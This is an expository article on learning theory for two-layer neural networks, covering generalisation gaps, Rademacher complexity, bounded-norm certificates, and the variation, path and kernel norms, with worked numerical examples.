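# Generalisation guarantees from bounded-norm representations in neural-network learning theory

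## Learning from samples and networks as sums of neurons

Statistical learning theory studies how well a rule fitted to a limited set of examples performs on new ones. A generalisation guarantee is a theorem that gives an upper bound, holding with high probability, on the fitted rule's error on new data, based on the number of examples used to fit it. These theorems are hard to obtain for neural networks because a network often has more adjustable parameters than there are examples.

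Some guarantees avoid the difficulty by depending on the size of the weights instead of their number. Suppose the function to be learned, the *target*, is a weighted sum or integral of neurons, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most *B*. Then a network can learn the target from a sample whose size depends on *B* and hardly at all on the number of neurons in the network, provided that training finds weights of comparable size. An explicit representation of this kind is a *bounded-norm certificate*.

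### Risk and the generalisation gap

The data are $n$ pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, independent draws from one unknown distribution. Each $x$ is a vector of $d$ numbers and each $y$ is its label. A loss $\ell(f(x),y)$ puts a price on predicting $f(x)$ when the answer is $y$; the commonest choice below is the squared loss $(f(x)-y)^2$. The *population risk* and the *empirical risk* of a predictor $f$ are

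$$L(f)=\mathbb E\,\ell(f(x),y),\qquad \widehat L(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f(x_i),y_i),$$

the average loss on new data and the average loss on the training data. Their difference $L(f)-\widehat L(f)$ is the *generalisation gap*. The *excess risk* is the amount by which $L(f)$ exceeds the risk of the best predictor under consideration, which may mean the best of all functions or the best in some class.

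A small gap alone is worth little, since a constant function has one. With the squared loss the excess risk has a concrete meaning. The target is the conditional mean $f^*(x)=\mathbb E[y\mid x]$, and

$$L(f)=\mathbb E\,(f(x)-f^*(x))^2+\mathbb E\,(y-f^*(x))^2 .$$

The second term is noise that no predictor can remove, so a predictor's excess risk relative to the best of all functions equals its mean squared distance from the target.

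To see where the trouble lies, let $\hat f$ minimise the empirical risk over a class $\mathcal F$, and let $f_{\mathcal F}$ be the member of the class with the lowest population risk. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, a survey of the theory, split the excess risk of $\hat f$ within the class into three brackets:

$$L(\hat f)-L(f_{\mathcal F})=\big[L(\hat f)-\widehat L(\hat f)\big]+\big[\widehat L(\hat f)-\widehat L(f_{\mathcal F})\big]+\big[\widehat L(f_{\mathcal F})-L(f_{\mathcal F})\big].$$

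The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat f$ minimises $\widehat L$. The last bracket involves a single function that does not depend on the sample, so by the law of large numbers it shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The first bracket is the generalisation gap of $\hat f$. The law of large numbers does not apply to it directly, because $\hat f$ depends on the same examples that are being averaged. The usual remedy, a crude one, is to bound the gap for every function in $\mathcal F$ at once, so that the bound holds whichever function training selects. This is called *uniform convergence*, and whether it works depends on how large $\mathcal F$ is, in a sense of "large" that needs careful definition.

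### Two-layer networks

The functions in question are those that a two-layer network computes:

$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^m a_k\,\sigma(w_k\cdot x+b_k).$$

Each term is a neuron, with input weights $w_k$, a bias $b_k$ and an output weight $a_k$. The number $m$ is the width of the network, which has $m(d+2)$ parameters in all. The fixed function $\sigma$ is the activation. The standard example is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\sigma(t)=\max(t,0)$, which is zero up to a kink and then rises in a straight line. (Many papers drop the bias and append a constant 1 to every input, which comes to the same thing.)

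The ReLU is *positively homogeneous*, meaning that $\sigma(\alpha t)=\alpha\,\sigma(t)$ for every $\alpha\ge 0$. In one dimension, for example, $6\,\sigma(x)$, $2\,\sigma(3x)$ and $0.01\,\sigma(600x)$ are the same function. We therefore cannot measure a neuron's size by its output weight or its input weights alone. The product $|a_k|\,\|w_k\|$ is unchanged by this rescaling, and the norms in the next section are all based on it.

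When the inner weights are fixed, $f$ is linear in the $a_k$, so the network is a weighted combination of functions from a large set. This combination can also be an infinite sum or an integral, in which case its total weight is still meaningful even though width no longer is.

### Why counting parameters fails

Earlier work measured a class by counting its weights or the ways it could label points. Baum and Haussler (1988), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, studied networks of threshold units, which output one of two values according to the sign of a weighted sum. They derived a sample size that suffices for generalisation and grows at least as fast as the number of weights. Such results rely on the *VC dimension* of a class of classifiers, the largest number $D$ of points that the class can label in all $2^D$ ways. For the worst distribution, the largest gap in the class is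 of order $\sqrt{D/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. Bartlett (1996), in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important than …*, observed that the known bounds on $D$ for neural networks are at least linear in the number of parameters.

For a network with 1.2 million weights and 50,000 training examples, $\sqrt{D/n}$ is about 4.9, ignoring constants and setting $D$ equal to the number of weights. This is meant to bound the difference between two error rates, which cannot exceed 1. A bound no better than what is known without data is *vacuous*, and a bound of this form becomes vacuous roughly when the parameters outnumber the examples.

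A better proof would not remove this weakness, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, first with the true labels and then with random ones. A network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons and 1,209,866 parameters reached 100% training accuracy and 50.51% test accuracy on the true labels. On random labels it still reached 99.34% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 10.61%, about the same as guessing. The gap between training and test accuracy was about 0.89 with random labels. A bound on this gap that depends only on the architecture and the sample size has to hold for both runs, so it must be at least about 0.89 for the true labels too.

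The same paper proves that a two-layer ReLU network with only $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ distinct inputs. The construction projects the inputs onto a line where they stay distinct, and puts one neuron's kink just before each projected point. The $k$-th neuron is then zero at all earlier points, so the equations for the output weights are triangular and can be solved point by point.

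Two networks with the same architecture and number of parameters can have output weights of very different sizes. Let the inputs be $1/n, 2/n, \dots, 1$, with kinks at $0, 1/n, \dots, (n-1)/n$ and all input weights equal to 1. If the labels alternate between $+1$ and $-1$, the fitted function has to zigzag with slopes of $\pm 2n$, and the absolute output weights add up to $4n^2-4n$, which is 39,600 for $n=100$. If the labels are instead $y=x$, the first neuron has output weight 1 and the rest have 0, so the total is 1.

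### Rademacher complexity

The quantity that most proofs use to measure a class is its ability to follow random noise. Write $z=(x,y)$, let $\mathcal G$ be a class of functions of $z$ (usually the losses of the predictors in $\mathcal F$), and let $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_n$ be independent coin flips with values $+1$ and $-1$. The *Rademacher complexity* of $\mathcal G$ on the sample is

$$\widehat R_n(\mathcal G)=\mathbb E_{\varepsilon}\,\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \varepsilon_i\,g(z_i).$$

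In words: draw random signs, find the function in the class that correlates best with them, and average that best correlation over the draws. The theorem that makes it useful appears in this form in E, Ma and Wu (2018), *A priori estimates of the population risk for two-layer neural networks*. If every $g$ in the class satisfies $|g|\le B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample, for all $g\in\mathcal G$ at once,

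$$\Big|\mathbb E\,g(z)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g(z_i)\Big|\;\le\;2\,\mathbb E\,\widehat R_n(\mathcal G)+B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The random signs enter the proof through a hypothetical second sample $z_1',\dots,z_n'$ from the same distribution. Since $\mathbb E\,g$ is the expected mean of $g$ over this sample, the expected largest gap in the class is at most the expected largest value of $\frac1n\sum_i (g(z_i')-g(z_i))$. Swapping $z_i$ with $z_i'$ flips the sign of the $i$-th term but leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so multiplying each term by a random sign $\varepsilon_i$ doesn't change this expectation. Splitting the sum into its two halves then gives a bound of twice the Rademacher complexity. The last term of the theorem accounts for how much the largest gap varies between samples. Replacing one example changes the gap by at most $2B/n$, so it stays close to its mean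 with high probability.

Two extreme classes show how the theorem behaves. If $\mathcal G$ holds a single function, the signs cancel on average and the complexity is 0. The theorem then reduces to an ordinary law of large numbers: with $n=10{,}000$, $B=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the training average lies within 0.027 of the true mean. If a class of classifiers can match any pattern of signs on the sample, its complexity is 1. The error indicator $(1-yf(x))/2$ halves this and the theorem doubles it again, so the bound on the gap exceeds 1 and is vacuous. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their random-label runs that the full class of networks of that architecture should be expected to have a complexity close to 1.

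A sharper uniform convergence argument cannot give a useful guarantee for the full class. Bartlett and colleagues, who define the complexity with absolute value bars around the sum, show that for functions with values in $[0,1]$, the expected largest gap is at least half the complexity minus $\sqrt{\ln 2/(2n)}$. A class with high complexity therefore contains functions whose training averages are far from their expected values, so uniform convergence requires a smaller class. Limiting the total weight provides one. For inputs with coordinates between $-1$ and 1, the class of two-layer ReLU networks with total weight at most $Q$ has complexity of order $Q\sqrt{\log d/n}$, whatever their width.

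### What a certificate consists of

Restricting the weights helps only if some network in the restricted class predicts well. A certificate is a proof that such a network exists. It consists of a representation (a specific list or distribution of neurons with their weights), an upper bound on the norm of those weights, and, if the representation is inexact, a bound on the approximation error.

The word comes from proofs about gradient descent, which often train the two layers of a network one after the other. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) has an inexact certificate. Once the first layer has found useful directions $w_j$, the proof constructs output weights $a^*$ for the $N$ neurons with

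$$\mathbb E\Big(f^*(x)-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N a_j^*\,\sigma_j(w_j\cdot x+b_j)\Big)^2\le\varepsilon^*,\qquad \|a^*\|\lesssim r^*,$$

where $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. A Rademacher argument then bounds the population loss of the output weights that training with a penalty on their size does find. The reasoning, in outline, is that $a^*$ is one of the candidates open to the training procedure. The minimiser of the penalised loss scores at least as well, and so cannot have both a poor fit and a large norm.

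An exact certificate appears in Cornacchia and Massoulié (2026), *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features*. Their labels depend on a few hidden binary variables, each of which leaves noisy copies of itself in a cluster of input coordinates. After one gradient step on the inner weights, the neurons in effect receive a single number that takes finitely many values, one for each distinguishable state of the hidden variables. With enough random biases, a linear system for the output weights then has a solution $a^*$ that reproduces the target at every one of those values, and

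$$\|a^*\|_2^2\le \frac{C\,M^2}{m\,\Delta^{2P}} .$$

Here $M$ is the largest absolute value of the target, $\Delta$ the smallest distance between two of the values, $P$ the degree of the polynomial activation, and $C$ a constant that does not depend on the width $m$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the absolute output weights is at most $\sqrt m\,\|a^*\|_2$. The factor $m$ in the bound then cancels, so the sum is at most $\sqrt C\,M/\Delta^P$, whatever the width. This limit grows as $\Delta$ shrinks, because states that the first layer barely separates require large weights.

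A certificate in this sense is a mathematical object used in a proof. Nobody trains or runs it, and writing it down usually requires knowledge of the target that a learner does not have. It is unrelated to the robustness certificates of research on adversarial inputs, which show that no small change to a given input alters a given network's answer, and it is not a score computed for a deployed model.

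### A priori and a posteriori bounds

Other authors do the same work without the word. E and colleagues speak of *a priori estimates*, a term they take from the numerical analysis of differential equations. There, an error bound for an approximate solution $\hat f_n$ can take either of two forms,

$$\|\hat f_n-f^*\|\le C n^{-\alpha}\,\|f^*\|\qquad\text{or}\qquad \|\hat f_n-f^*\|\le C n^{-\beta}\,\|\hat f_n\|,$$

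with possibly different norms in each place. The first is a priori: its right-hand side contains only the true solution, and it holds before anyone has computed anything. The second is a posteriori, and one evaluates it on the solution that the computation returned.

In learning, an a priori bound depends on the norm of the target, and an a posteriori bound depends on the norm of the trained network. The a posteriori bound has the practical advantage that the trained network's norm can be measured. However, it does not explain why training produced a small norm, and it is vacuous when the norm is huge, even if the network predicts well. An a priori bound gives in advance the number of samples needed for a given target, but in applications the target's norm is unknown, and the bound covers only training procedures that provably find a solution of comparable norm. E and colleagues guarantee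 such a solution by adding a penalty on the norm to the training loss. To prove their a priori bound, they apply an a posteriori bound to the penalised solution, then use an approximate representation of the target to show that this solution's norm cannot be large.

### Origins

Both lines of thought go back to the 1990s. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered targets with a finite value of $C_f=\int|\omega|\,|\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega$, where $\hat f$ is the Fourier transform of $f$, and networks of sigmoidal neurons, whose activation levels off at 0 and 1. On a ball of radius $r$, some network of $m$ such neurons has mean squared error at most $(2rC_f)^2/m$, with output weights whose absolute values sum to at most $2rC_f$. With $r=1$ and $C_f=5$, a thousand neurons bring the error down to 0.1 and ten thousand to 0.01, while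 the total weight never needs to exceed 10. In present terms this is an inexact certificate, although Barron warned that $C_f$ can itself be exponentially large in $d$. Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, turned the theorem into an a priori risk bound of order $C_f\sqrt{(d/n)\log n}$ for $n$ samples. The estimation error in this argument still grew with the number of parameters, so reaching the best rate meant limiting the network to about $C_f\sqrt{n/(d\log n)}$ neurons. Bartlett removed this dependence for classification in 1996. He replaced the VC dimension with a version that counts only labellings the network can produce with a margin of at least $\gamma$. For two-layer sigmoid networks with output weights summing to at most $A$, he showed that this dimension is of order $A^2d/\gamma^2$, up to logarithmic factors, with no limit on the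 number of hidden neurons. The ordinary VC dimension of the same class can be infinite. His proof uses a lemma of Maurey, taken from Barron's work, which says that an average of arbitrarily many bounded functions lies close to an average of a few of them.

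## Measuring a representation: variation, path and kernel norms

Most functions that a network can compute have many representations as sums of neurons, and their total weights can differ greatly. We therefore measure the target function by the smallest total weight over all its representations, including those with infinitely many neurons.

### The variation norm

Let every neuron have input weights of length 1, and write

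$$f(x)=c_0+\int \sigma(w\cdot x+b)\,d\mu(w,b),\qquad \|w\|=1 .$$

Here $c_0$ is a constant and $\mu$ is a signed measure, which assigns a positive or negative amount of weight to each set of neurons. Its *total variation* $|\mu|$ is the amount of positive weight plus the amount of negative weight, both counted as positive numbers. For a finite network of distinct neurons, $\mu$ puts weight $a_k$ on the $k$-th neuron, and $|\mu|=\sum_k|a_k|$. If the weight has a density $p$ relative to a probability distribution $\pi$ over neurons, then $|\mu|=\int|p|\,d\pi$. The *variation norm* is

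$$\|f\|_V=\inf\big\{\,|\mu| \;:\; \mu \text{ and some } c_0 \text{ represent } f\,\big\},$$

and it is infinite if $f$ has no such representation. Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, built a theory of learning on this norm. The condition $\|w\|=1$ is essential, because without it rescaling could make the total weight as small as we like.

Li and Wang (2026) also give a geometric definition in *Sharp embeddings between quasi-Banach Besov spaces and shallow ReLU variation spaces*. They consider the set of all weighted averages of unit neurons and their negatives, together with the limits of such averages. The variation norm of $f$ is the smallest factor by which this set must be scaled to contain $f$. The triangle inequality holds because if $f/s$ and $g/t$ both lie in the set, then so does their weighted average $(f+g)/(s+t)$.

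### Why the definition needs an infimum

Different neurons can cancel. Since $\sigma(t)-\sigma(-t)=t$ for every $t$, in one dimension we have

$$\sigma(x+1)-\sigma(-x-1)+\sigma(x-1)-\sigma(1-x)-2\sigma(x)+2\sigma(-x)=(x+1)+(x-1)-2x=0 .$$

These six neurons have a total weight of 8, but their outputs sum to zero for every input. If we add 1,000 copies of this combination to the single neuron $\sigma(x)$, the function stays the same while the total weight rises from 1 to 7,999. A bound based on that total would be thousands of times looser than necessary.

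For functions of one variable, Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, found the infimum exactly:

$$\|f\|_V=\max\Big(\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}|f''(x)|\,dx,\;\;|f'(-\infty)+f'(+\infty)|\Big).$$

We take the second derivative in the generalised sense, so a kink contributes the size of its change in slope. We can derive the formula from the only two unit neurons that have their kink at a given point $t$, the forward one $\sigma(x-t)$ and the backward one $\sigma(t-x)$, with weights $\alpha(t)$ and $\beta(t)$. Both neurons raise the slope by 1 at $t$, so $\alpha+\beta$ must equal $f''$. Far to the right only forward neurons are active and far to the left only backward ones, so the integral of $\alpha-\beta$ is $f'(+\infty)+f'(-\infty)$. The total absolute weight at $t$ is $|\alpha|+|\beta|$, which equals the larger of $|\alpha+\beta|$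 and $|\alpha-\beta|$. Its integral over $t$ is therefore at least as large as each of the two quantities in the formula, and we can distribute $\alpha-\beta$ so that it equals the larger one.

A single ReLU has norm 1 by this formula. The functions $x$ and $|x|$ both have norm 2, and the tent $\sigma(x+1)-2\sigma(x)+\sigma(x-1)$ has norm 4. In the previous section, a network that fitted 100 alternating labels had output weights adding up to 39,600. Savarese and colleagues prove that joining the data points with straight lines gives a fit of minimal norm. For these labels, the joined line has 98 interior kinks with a change in slope of 400 at each, so every fit has norm at least 39,200.

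The definition above does not count biases or $c_0$ in the norm. Many authors do count the bias, treating it as one more input weight on a constant input of 1. For inputs of length at most $R$, this raises the norm by a factor of at most $\sqrt{1+R^2}$, apart from the contribution of the constant term. Sampling bounds use the convention that counts the bias, because a class with unrestricted constants contains arbitrarily large functions and has unbounded complexity.

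### Path norm and weight decay

The *path norm* applies to a particular network with parameters $\theta$ and needs no minimisation:

$$\|\theta\|_P=\sum_{k=1}^m |a_k|\,\|w_k\| .$$

The name "path norm" comes from *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015), which multiplies the absolute weights along each path from an input coordinate to the output and sums these products over all paths. In a two-layer network, the path through coordinate $i$ and neuron $k$ contributes $|a_k|\,|w_{ki}|$, so the sum is $\sum_k |a_k|\,\|w_k\|_1$, the path norm with $\|w_k\|_1=\sum_i|w_{ki}|$. A large weight into a neuron whose output weight is zero adds nothing to the sum, which is reasonable because that weight has no effect on the function.

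The path norm is never smaller than the variation norm. By homogeneity,

$$a_k\,\sigma(w_k\cdot x+b_k)=a_k\|w_k\|\;\sigma\!\Big(\frac{w_k}{\|w_k\|}\cdot x+\frac{b_k}{\|w_k\|}\Big),$$

so the network is a sum of unit neurons with weights $a_k\|w_k\|$. This is one of the representations over which the infimum runs, and its total variation is at most $\sum_k|a_k|\|w_k\|$. The gap can be very wide, as with the 7,999 above.

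In the other direction, *The Barron Space and the Flow-induced Function Spaces for Neural Network Models* (E, Ma and Wu, 2021) shows that networks of moderate path norm are enough to approximate functions of finite norm. The paper calls the space of these functions *Barron space* and the norm the Barron norm. For ReLU neurons, it is the variation norm with the bias included. It differs from Barron's Fourier quantity $C_f$, which can be used to bound it from above. For every function $f$ in the space and every width $m$, some network of that width approximates $f$ with mean squared error at most $3\|f\|^2/m$ and has path norm at most $2\|f\|$. Conversely, if a sequence of networks with path norms at most $Q$ converges at every input to a continuous function, that function has norm at most $Q$. For example, networks with path norms below 5 cannot converge to a function of norm 10, however wide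 they become.

Practitioners rarely penalise the path norm directly, but they very often use *weight decay*, which adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k(a_k^2+\|w_k\|_2^2)$ to the training loss. For each neuron,

$$\tfrac12\big(a_k^2+\|w_k\|_2^2\big)=|a_k|\,\|w_k\|_2+\tfrac12\big(|a_k|-\|w_k\|_2\big)^2\;\ge\;|a_k|\,\|w_k\|_2 .$$

This is the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, with equality when $|a_k|=\|w_k\|_2$. A ReLU network can always reach equality, because multiplying the input weights and the bias by $c=\sqrt{|a_k|/\|w_k\|_2}$ and dividing the output weight by $c$ doesn't change the function. For example, a neuron with output weight 8 and an input weight of length 0.5 has path norm 4 and a weight-decay penalty of 32.125. With $c=4$, both weights become 2 and the penalty drops to 4.

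Any minimiser of the loss with weight decay is therefore balanced, and its penalty is exactly $\lambda$ times its path norm. Neyshabur and colleagues proved this for networks without separate biases, and Savarese and colleagues extended the proof to biases that carry no penalty. The result applies to minimisers, so partway through training the weights may be unbalanced, and the squared difference in the identity above then adds to the penalty.

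Although weight decay penalises squared weights, its combined penalty on the two layers acts like a sum of absolute values, which tends to favour solutions with few active neurons. *PathProx* (2022) uses this equivalence in a training algorithm that replaces weight decay with the path-norm form of the penalty. Savarese and colleagues add that for $N$ training points some minimiser needs at most $N+1$ neurons. Once the network is that wide, the minimum of its weight-decay objective equals the minimum of $\widehat L(f)+\lambda\|f\|_V$ over all functions $f$. The problem over functions is convex in $\mu$, although the original problem is not convex in the weights.

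In a small experiment, Savarese and colleagues trained networks of 20 and 100 neurons to fit ten points on a line with $\lambda=10^{-5}$. Both networks reached the smallest possible norm for these points, 4.35, but they learned different functions. Between some points, a gradual change of slope gives the same norm as an abrupt one, because $\int|f''|$ depends only on the total change, so the norm alone need not determine what the network predicts between the data points.

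### The kernel norm

Now fix a probability distribution $\pi$ over unit neurons before seeing any data, and allow only the output weights to vary. To keep the formulas short, let $w$ include the bias and $x$ a constant coordinate. Functions then have the form

$$f(x)=\int a(w)\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\,d\pi(w),\qquad \|f\|_\pi^2=\inf_a\int a(w)^2\,d\pi(w),$$

where the infimum runs over all $a$ that give $f$. This is the *kernel norm*. The functions for which it is finite form a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a space with an inner product determined by a single similarity function between inputs, the kernel $k_\pi(x,x')=\int\sigma(w\cdot x)\,\sigma(w\cdot x')\,d\pi(w)$. As Bach explains, one can approximate learning in this space by drawing many neurons at random from $\pi$, leaving them as they are, and fitting the output weights with a penalty on their squares.

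The kernel norm is at least as large as the variation norm. Given any $a$ that represents $f$, the measure $d\mu=a\,d\pi$ has total variation $\int|a|\,d\pi$. Since $\pi$ is a probability distribution and squaring is convex, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\|f\|_V\;\le\;\int|a|\,d\pi\;\le\;\Big(\int a^2\,d\pi\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Taking the infimum over $a$ gives $\|f\|_V\le\|f\|_\pi$. Jensen's inequality holds with equality when $|a|$ is constant, that is, when $\pi$ samples each neuron in proportion to its share of the total weight.

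The function $f(x)=3\sigma(x)+\sigma(-x)$ has variation norm 4. If $\pi$ gives each neuron probability $\frac12$, the output weights must be $a=6$ and $a=2$, and the kernel norm is $\sqrt{(36+4)/2}\approx4.47$. With probabilities $\frac34$ and $\frac14$, both output weights are 4, so the kernel norm is also 4.

The same adjustment works for any function in the variation space. Let $\mu$ represent $f$ with finite total variation. Sample neurons from the normalised absolute measure of $\mu$, and give each one the output weight $+|\mu|$ or $-|\mu|$, according to the sign of $\mu$ there. This represents $f$ again, now with a constant $|a|$, so its kernel norm for that $\pi$ is at most $|\mu|$. Together with the Jensen argument this gives

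$$\|f\|_V=\inf_\pi\|f\|_\pi\qquad\text{and}\qquad \{f:\|f\|_V<\infty\}=\bigcup_\pi\{f:\|f\|_\pi<\infty\}.$$

E and colleagues state the union in their paper on a priori estimates, and interpret it to mean that a two-layer network is a kernel method whose kernel is adapted to the data. They also use the resampling step to prove that, for ReLU neurons, a family of norms coincides. Each norm is defined by averaging the $p$-th power of $|a|$, for some $p$ between 1 and infinity, and then minimising over $\pi$ as well.

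The union is a vector space, but it is not a kernel space under the variation norm. A kernel space's norm comes from an inner product, so it satisfies $\|f+g\|^2+\|f-g\|^2=2\|f\|^2+2\|g\|^2$. The variation norm violates this identity for $f=\sigma(x)$ and $g=\sigma(-x)$. Both functions have norm 1, while their sum $|x|$ and difference $x$ both have norm 2, so the left side is 8 and the right side is 4.

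For a particular $\pi$ the kernel norm can be much larger than the variation norm, or infinite. E and colleagues give the example of a single ReLU neuron, which has variation norm 1 but infinite kernel norm when $\pi$ is uniform. The neuron can be approximated by spreading its weight over a small patch of similar neurons that has probability $\varepsilon$ under $\pi$. The output weights on the patch must be $1/\varepsilon$, so their mean absolute value is 1 but their root mean square is $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$. For a patch with probability one in a million, the root mean square is 1,000, and it grows without limit as the patch shrinks towards the single neuron.

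Both norms are finite for linear functions. On $D$-dimensional inputs without biases, $v\cdot x=\sigma(v\cdot x)-\sigma(-v\cdot x)$, so a linear function with $\|v\|_2=1$ has variation norm at most 2. If $\pi$ is uniform over unit vectors, the smallest-norm weights are $a(w)=2D\,(v\cdot w)$ and the kernel norm is $2\sqrt D$, which is 20 for $D=100$ and 200 for $D=10{,}000$. Bach also finds that the kernel norm grows with the square root of the dimension.

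The uniform distribution does much better on the function $\|x\|_2$. By symmetry, $\|x\|_2$ is the average of $\sigma(w\cdot x)$ over all directions, multiplied by about $2.5\sqrt D$. The output weights in this representation are all equal, so their mean absolute value and root mean square are the same. A uniform $\pi$ suits targets that depend equally on all directions, but works poorly for targets that depend on only a few. A later section covers how this affects the number of samples needed.

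### Which functions have a finite norm

A unit neuron's output changes between two inputs by at most the distance between them, so a function of variation norm $V$ changes by at most $V$ times that distance. Functions with jumps or infinitely steep slopes therefore have no finite norm. Some continuous functions with bounded slopes don't either. E and Wojtowytsch (2020) prove in *Representation formulas and pointwise properties for Barron functions* that a function of finite norm cannot have kinks along a curved or fractal set. The kinks of one ReLU neuron lie on a flat hyperplane, and no combination of neurons with finite total weight can produce a sharp kink along a curve. This rules out even simple functions, such as the distance to a circle in the plane.

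Sufficiently smooth functions have finite norm, but the smoothness required grows with the dimension $d$. Ongie, Willett and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, extended the one-dimensional formula to several variables and deduced that a function with more than $d+1$ absolutely integrable derivatives has finite norm. Li and Wang work with Besov spaces $B^s_{p,q}$, which measure smoothness of order $s$ and, for small $p$, allow irregularities confined to small regions. For ReLU neurons and $p<1$, $s>1+d/p$ guarantees a finite norm, and they show that this threshold cannot be lowered.

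Conversely, a finite norm implies smoothness of order only 2 in the same sense, whatever the dimension. The two thresholds are far apart when $d$ is large, and many useful functions lie between them. For example, a single neuron in 1,000 dimensions has norm 1 despite having a kink. Counting derivatives can therefore show that a target's norm is finite, but it is little help in judging whether a less smooth target has a small norm.

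### Matching the norm to the data

So far $\|w\|$ has mostly been the Euclidean length. The right choice depends on what we know about the inputs, because the value of a neuron depends on $w\cdot x$, and by Hölder's inequality

$$|w\cdot x|\le\|w\|_1\max_i|x_i|\qquad\text{and}\qquad|w\cdot x|\le\|w\|_2\,\|x\|_2 .$$

Measuring input weights by $\|w\|_1$, the sum of absolute values, is paired with a bound on each coordinate of the data, while measuring them by Euclidean length is paired with a bound on the length of the data vectors. Li and Wang's geometric definition and the arguments about path and kernel norms work for both choices. Weight decay controls only the Euclidean version of the path norm, so keeping the $\ell_1$ path norm small requires penalising it explicitly.

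The choice between the $\ell_1$ and Euclidean norms can change a function's norm and the data bound by factors of up to $\sqrt d$, but it does not change which functions have a finite norm or the order in $n$. Since $\|w\|_2\le\|w\|_1\le\sqrt d\,\|w\|_2$, the $\ell_1$ norm of a function is between 1 and $\sqrt d$ times its Euclidean norm. A data vector with coordinates between $-1$ and 1 can have Euclidean length up to $\sqrt d$. Bach's estimate of the generalisation gap contains the product of the norm, the data bound and a factor that is $\sqrt{2\ln(d+1)}$ for the $\ell_1$ pairing and 1 for the Euclidean one.

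The table gives the resulting products for one neuron with output weight 1 and no bias, when $d=10{,}000$ and the coordinates lie between $-1$ and 1, so inputs have length at most 100.

| Input weights of the neuron | $\ell_1$ weights, bounded coordinates | Euclidean weights, bounded length |
|---|---|---|
| One weight of 1, the rest 0 | $1\times1\times4.3=4.3$ | $1\times100=100$ |
| All 10,000 weights equal to 0.01 | $100\times1\times4.3=430$ | $1\times100=100$ |

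The $\ell_1$ pairing is about 23 times better for the neuron that uses a single coordinate and about four times worse for the one that uses them all. This is why theorems about selecting a few relevant inputs out of many use $\ell_1$ weights. If the data vectors have length at most 1, the Euclidean products in the table fall from 100 to 1. So a target with "norm 5" may be easy or hard to learn, depending on the norm used and the size of the inputs.

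### Activations that are not homogeneous

Everything above assumes that scale can be moved between the two layers without changing the function. This fails for sigmoid and tanh activations, so the path norm is no longer a sensible measure for them. For example, a sigmoid neuron with zero input weight and zero bias always outputs $\frac12$. With output weight $a$ it contributes $a/2$ to the network's output, yet its path norm is 0 even when the norm includes the bias. A network could therefore represent arbitrarily large constants with a path norm of 0.

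Threshold units are a more extreme case, because rescaling their input weights and bias doesn't change the output. Weight decay can therefore shrink the input weights towards zero without affecting what the network computes. *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026) shows that only the penalty on the output weights then remains.

In 1993, Barron measured the size of a representation by its output weights alone. This is meaningful for sigmoids because each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, but it ignores each neuron's steepness. Savarese and colleagues point out that in Barron's construction the input weights grow without limit as the approximation improves, since the sigmoids have to imitate sudden steps. One remedy is to restrict the input weights to a fixed bounded set. E and colleagues object that a nearly flat neuron then adds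 as much to the measure as the steepest one allowed, which leads to loose bounds for simple functions.

Li, Ma and Wu (2020), in *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms*, charge for both layers:

$$\|\theta\|_{\tilde P}=\sum_k|a_k|\big(\|w_k\|_1+|b_k|+1\big).$$

The extra 1 comes from their proof, which replaces the activation with a small ReLU network in one variable, $\sigma(t)\approx\sum_j\alpha_j\max(\beta_jt+\gamma_j,0)$. Substituting $t=w_k\cdot x+b_k$ turns the whole network into a ReLU network. The new input weights and bias of each neuron have total size at most

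$$|\beta_j|\big(\|w_k\|_1+|b_k|\big)+|\gamma_j|\;\le\;\big(|\beta_j|+|\gamma_j|\big)\big(\|w_k\|_1+|b_k|+1\big),$$

and the 1 is needed to cover the shift $\gamma_j$. The path norm of the resulting ReLU network is then at most $\gamma(\sigma)\,\|\theta\|_{\tilde P}$, up to an arbitrarily small error, where

$$\gamma(\sigma)=\int|\sigma''(t)|\,(|t|+1)\,dt+\inf_t\big(|\sigma(t)|+(|t|+2)|\sigma'(t)|\big).$$

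This factor is 1 for ReLU, 1.5 for the sigmoid, about 2.7 for GELU (a smoothed ReLU) and 5 for tanh. A complexity bound for ReLU networks therefore carries over to these activations up to a small constant. The method requires activations that approach straight lines at both ends, as all the common ones do. For ReLU itself, we can make the extra term $t\sum_k|a_k|$ as small as we like by multiplying the output weights by a tiny number $t$ and dividing the input weights and biases by $t$.

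Some of the identities no longer hold. E and colleagues note that the norms for different powers $p$ no longer agree, because the proof that they are equal relies on rescaling individual neurons. *On the Representation of Solutions to Elliptic PDEs in Barron Spaces* (2021) proves that they agree again if the input weights lie in a fixed ball and only the output weights count towards the norm. Two inclusions replace the exact equality with a union of kernel spaces. Li and colleagues show that their space contains every kernel space whose neuron distribution has bounded support, and that the union of all kernel spaces contains theirs.

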